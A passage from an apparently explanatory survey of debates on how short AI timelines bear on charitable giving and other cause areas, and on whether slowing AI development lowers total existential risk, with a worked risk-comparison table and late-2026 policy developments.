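The dispute is about large donors. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small ones.

### Whether other causes still matter

*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), by Hayley Clatterbuck and a colleague at the research group Rethink Priorities, examines three versions of the claim that a short window makes all work outside AI pointless.

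On the first version, aligned superintelligence will soon solve every other problem. Clatterbuck and her colleague reply that inventing a solution is often the easy part. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but they don't help people whose governments stop paying for clinics. No industry is working to preserve malaria, so AI would probably help end it, but opponents of other solutions will have AI too. Meat companies, for example, could use it to make factory farms cheaper and larger. Even if AI solved a problem in five years, the good done before then would still count.

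The second version is that nothing else matters because misaligned AI will kill everyone. But if the chance of that is 10%, other work keeps 90% of its expected value. The third is that AI will change the world so much that people should wait and make new plans afterwards. But experts would leave a field that stopped work, and the same uncertainty affects plans for AI. Clatterbuck and her colleague recall that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, none of which came about.

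These replies show that short timelines don't make other work useless, but several commenters thought that was the wrong question. Work on malaria might keep all its value and still do less good than work on AI. One commenter suggested the more moderate claim that AI reduces the value of other causes by 50–90%. The reply was that no single discount fits every project, and some become more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more once AI can supply the knowledge needed to make the weapons.

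How soon a project delivers its benefits is a better guide for donors than its general cause. A mosquito net lasts about three years, so a donor who expects transformative AI in five can still count on nearly all its benefit. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist in their thirties, argues for giving to global health soon because if superintelligence goes badly, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need their help as much.

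Longer projects may have to change. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) addresses people who fund causes such as animal welfare. He argues that if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulatory approval could become the main obstacle, so funders should support work on approval now. A commenter found it strange to accept short AGI timelines without considering a move into AI. Conrad agreed that funders should consider it, but thought most had an advantage in the field they knew. He added that this reasoning might still be a form of denial.

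### Slowing AI down

All of these plans take the length of the window as given. Governments and companies could also try to lengthen it by developing AI more slowly. Whether that reduces total risk depends on how the transition risk from AI compares with the state risks that build up during the delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay gives researchers more time to make the transition safe, but also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a friendly superintelligence might have ended.

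Suppose these background risks come to 0.1% a year. Over ten years they add up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about one percentage point. A ten-year delay therefore has to reduce the risk of the transition by about one point to be worthwhile. More exactly, if the background risk is b a year and the delay lowers the transition risk from a to a′, humanity is more likely to survive if

(1 − b)¹⁰ × (1 − a′) > 1 − a

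The table gives the reduction needed for two starting levels of transition risk. The reduction needed is slightly smaller when the transition is very dangerous, because humanity then has less of a future to lose by waiting.

| Background risk | Total over ten years | Reduction needed if the transition risk is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% a year (Ord's figure for natural risks) | 0.001% | 0.0009 points | 0.0005 points |
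| 0.07% a year (all of Ord's risks except AI) | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |

McAleese guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. A ten-year delay would then remove about ten points of risk from superintelligence while adding about one point of background risk. If research made only a fifth as much progress, the delay would still be worthwhile at a background risk of 0.1% a year, but not at 1%.

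The estimate of one point a year is very rough, but the comparison leaves a wide margin for error. It also assumes that a friendly superintelligence would end all the background risks. If it wouldn't, people would face some of those risks with or without the delay, and waiting would add less risk.

But the background risk might not stay constant. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because AI might already help people make pathogens and great powers might fight over who builds superintelligence first. A delay that stopped AI at that stage would prolong the danger, but an earlier delay, or one that also restricted the dangerous abilities, might not. McAleese adds that surplus computing hardware could increase the risk from AI. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, progress could be very fast when the pause ended,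 leaving less time to react.

It also matters who slows down. If one careful company stops and a careless rival catches up, the transition may become more dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor have a similar concern about countries. They expect the future to be worth less if AI research is automated in 2045 than in 2035, largely because China is more likely to lead. Their figures are for a world in which AI simply takes longer to develop, and an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together could have quite different results.

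Delay would also harm people alive now if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes but rejects Bostrom's answer that, although faster progress might save billions of lives, extinction would prevent far more than 10²³ future ones, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more. Delay can still be worthwhile for someone who counts only people alive today, but it has to reduce the risk by more. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise have ended all deaths at once, which is an extreme assumption, a ten-year delay would mean some 600 million deaths in a population of about eight billion. If the transition to advanced AI carried a 10% risk of extinction, the delay would have to reduce that risk by about seven percentage points to save more people than it lost.

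A delay would need broad agreement, and diplomacy is slow. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China were both possible.

By late 2026, governments and companies had agreed to more modest measures. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This followed voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States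 nor China signed it. Auditors and alerts could help a government decide when to slow AI down, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop it.
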